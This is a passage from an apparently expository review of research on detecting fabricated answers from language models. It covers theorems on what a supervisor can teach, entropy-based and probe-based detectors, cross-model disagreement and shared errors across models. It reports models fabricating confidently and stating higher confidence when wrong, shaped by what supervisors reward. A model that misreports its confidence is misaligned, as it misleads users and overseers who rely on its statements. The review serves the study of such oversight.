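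The paper is also unclear about when the theorem applies. In a remark, Mason and Anand explain that their supervisor represents checks on a finished system answering users, and they exclude retraining for honesty from the paper's scope. But the theorem is about what a model can learn from rewards, and a finished model has normally stopped learning. Their abstract nevertheless extends the results to every training procedure, including RLHF.

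The proof rules out one obvious remedy, a chain of judges in which each sees only the previous judge's verdict, because later judges cannot recover information that an earlier one lost. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't apply to a panel whose members all read the original answer.

### What the authors consider proved

Mason and Anand distinguish three kinds of claim: formal results that follow from their definitions, empirical claims that come from experiments, and an informal argument that links the definitions to real language models. They verified the formal results with Lean, a program that checks proofs.

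Lean verified less than the second theorem states. The proof assumes that the adjustment depends only on what the supervisor observes, and that the supervisor observes the same thing in both worlds. It then derives in two lines that the adjustments are equal. Lean did not verify the conclusion that the model therefore cannot learn to be honest, which the paper says "follows informally".

The theorems don't imply that models will fabricate, let alone confidently. If a supervisor gave full marks for abstaining whenever a claim took too much effort to check, the model would learn to abstain in both worlds, which is equally consistent with the second theorem. Mason and Anand say that the theorem proves only that the behaviour must be the same in both worlds, and that the bias towards fabrication is an empirical observation about what supervisors prefer. Neither theorem includes a term for confidence,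 so only their experiment supports the inversion they report in stated confidence.

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves a less pessimistic result about detectors that see only statements. The detector receives true statements one at a time, can check whether the model would produce any given statement, and must eventually settle correctly on whether the model ever hallucinates. This is impossible for most collections of possible worlds if the detector learns from true statements alone, but always possible if it also receives false statements labelled as false.

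The positive result shows that labelled errors can make detection possible without access to the model's internals, but its practical use is limited. Every possible statement eventually arrives with a label, so the detector can wait for a labelled falsehood that the model would produce. There is no limit on how long that takes, and the verdict applies to the model as a whole, not to a particular answer.

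### Releasing the model's entropy

Mason and Anand propose that AI providers release the entropy of each word along with the text. If the candidates for the next word have probabilities p, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log p

The entropy is 0 when one word has all the probability and about 0.69 when two words are equally likely. The model already computes these probabilities, so exporting the entropy adds about 2.4% overhead to generating an answer.

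The first theorem still holds if the reader can also see the model's entropy. A fixed model given only the question produces the same probabilities in both worlds, and so the same entropy. Evidence that entropy helps detect fabrication has to come from experiments, which vary the questions and keep the world fixed.

In the experiment described earlier, with 200 questions and four small models, entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.757. Mason and Anand also simulated a supervisor who can check only some of the responses and replaces any fabrication found with an abstention. With no checks, 75.8% of the responses were right.

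| Share of responses checked | Chosen by length | Chosen by entropy | Entropy, plus a lookup for citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| 20% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| 30% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 91.8% |

Entropy beat length by 2.5, 3.9 and 2.6 percentage points. If every error the supervisor found counted as corrected, checking the 30% of responses selected by entropy caught about 60% of the errors, compared with 49% when responses were selected by length and 30% when they were selected at random.

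Entropy's advantage over a good text-only check is probably smaller than the table suggests. The only text signal in the table is length, which had an AUROC of just 0.63. Mason and Anand also tried combining several text features, which reached at most 0.70, but they left that combination out of the budget comparison. They had also balanced the test so that right and wrong answers in each category were of similar length, which removed much of the information a length-based check relies on.

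The method fails on invented citations, which the models generated with lower entropy than real ones. A supervisor who checked the high-entropy citations first would start with the genuine ones. Mason and Anand therefore add a lookup to check whether the cited source exists. This helped at the two larger budgets but slightly reduced accuracy at the smallest.

A detector that reads the model's activations may do better on such details. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. That comparison has no separate figure for citations. The labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet with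 web search, which caught 81% of the planted errors in a test and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model could also detect fabrications in text written by other models. An outsider can run a closed chatbot's answer through an open model and get useful evidence of fabrication without access to the chatbot's own probabilities. This is hard to reconcile with a broad reading of the claim that text alone is not enough to detect fabrication.

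### Whether fabrications have high or low entropy

Mason and Anand are inconsistent about whether fabrications have higher or lower entropy than facts. In one chart, a known fact has an average entropy of about 0.13, plausible fabrications have high entropy and obvious ones have very high entropy. But in the caption of another chart they describe fabrications as having lower entropy than facts, and in the background section they write that models often fabricate with low entropy. The AUROC doesn't resolve the inconsistency, because one can rank answers by entropy in either direction.

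The paper's account of the detector requires that fabrications usually have high entropy, with low-entropy invented citations as the exception. Its explanation of inverted confidence requires the opposite, that models invent fluently and hesitate over obscure facts. If models are in fact less certain of their words when they fabricate, fluency cannot explain why they would report more confidence. Anyone who wanted to use the detector would first have to test whether fabrications have higher or lower entropy than true statements on their own model.

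The entropy of a model's predictions sometimes barely differs between recalled and invented facts. In *Contrastive Projection* (2026), it was 2.14 for the height of the real Mount Cook and 2.36 for the height of the fictional Mount Silverhorn, too close to tell recall from invention.

An answer's average entropy can also hide a short burst of uncertainty, such as at a single date the model had to guess. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) combined the average with the maximum. This measure's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that generate several answers, which need far more compute.

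### Comparing answers from several models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues at MIT and other institutions took a different approach, which needs only text. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares a model's answers with those of similar models from other developers. As an example, Hamidieh told MIT News that ChatGPT may give the same answer every time and still be wrong, but that a different answer from Claude or Gemini is a reason for doubt.

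The method turns each answer into an embedding and measures how similar two answers are in meaning. It then calculates three quantities:

- Inconsistency is 1 minus the average similarity among the model's own answers.
- Total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the group.
- Cross-model disagreement is total uncertainty minus inconsistency.

Suppose a model invents the same finding for Dr. Yamamoto every time. Its answers have a similarity of 1 to each other, but an average similarity of only 0.3 to the other models' answers. Its inconsistency is 0, so the answer would pass a consistency check. Its total uncertainty is 0.7, all of it from disagreement with the other models.

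Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. To keep the number of answers equal, they compared ten answers from one model with two from each of the five. These are the AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones with Mistral-7B, which was also one of the four models in the entropy experiment:

| Signal | Average over eight question sets |
|---|---|
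| Average entropy | 0.57 |
| Inconsistency of the model's own answers | 0.62 |
| Best of the other earlier methods | 0.64 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.72 |

Entropy scored much lower here than the 0.757 that Mason and Anand report for separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Someone who asks mostly about real subjects would need the sorting that the table measures.

With all models and tasks pooled, total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.75 and inconsistency 0.71. The new method also raised the AUROC for two commercial models on SimpleQA, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now old, and with an AUROC of 0.58 the method still identifies wrong answers poorly.

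Comparing answers across models helps most with errors that a model repeats. Among the 5% of answers that models repeated most consistently, the models disagreed with each other significantly more on the wrong answers than on the right ones.

This does not contradict the first theorem. If Dr. Yamamoto's study were real but absent from every model's training text, the models would probably invent different findings, just as they would if it did not exist. A user who saw them disagree could conclude that the answer was a guess and should not be relied on, but could not tell whether the study existed. The user would still be relying on text, but would need other models' answers for comparison, and those answers carry information from the other models' training.

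Access to a model's internals does not always give better results than text alone. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods under the same conditions. On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, methods that used only text had an average AUROC of 0.70, about the same as those that read activations, and methods based on probabilities averaged 0.68. The best activation-based method reached 0.82, against 0.74 for the best text-only one. No AUROC in the main results is below 0.5, though many are very close to it. *OpenHalDet* may have reversed scores that would have given an AUROC below 0.5, so its results cannot rule out inverted confidence.

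### When the models share an error

Comparison fails when the other models make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how often this happens when two models judge whether a claim is true. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

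p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs from the same family, both will accept 9.8%. At 0.26, the average for pairs from different families, both will accept 8.2%. In their tests, which used probes on 15 open models, choosing a different family lowered the rate from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Using more accurate models would often help more than using more varied ones.

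A reader can detect some of these shared errors from the text alone by checking for contradictions. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, both must be wrong about one of the claims. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent, so this check doesn't detect its error.

A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so models that get it wrong must agree. Two models are unlikely to invent the same finding or birthday, because there are many possibilities. This is why Hamidieh and colleagues found the method most useful for questions that have many possible wrong answers but only one right answer, which models phrase alike. It did badly on TruthfulQA, where Mistral's AUROC was 0.58. They attribute this to the variety of acceptable answers, but the questions also target common misconceptions, which several models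 may have learned from similar text.

Disagreement can also count against a correct answer. On grade-school maths, cross-model disagreement alone had an AUROC of 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the five models on that test. The other models failed many of the problems it solved, so they often disagreed with its correct answers.

Agreement among models is weak evidence that an answer is correct, even when many models are compared. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often choose the same wrong option, and do so more often when both are accurate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on difficult science questions and found that 48% of the answers it repeated in at least 80% of its attempts were wrong. Claude models made some of the same errors more often than chance would explain. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian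 Law?* (2026) reports that models which answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.
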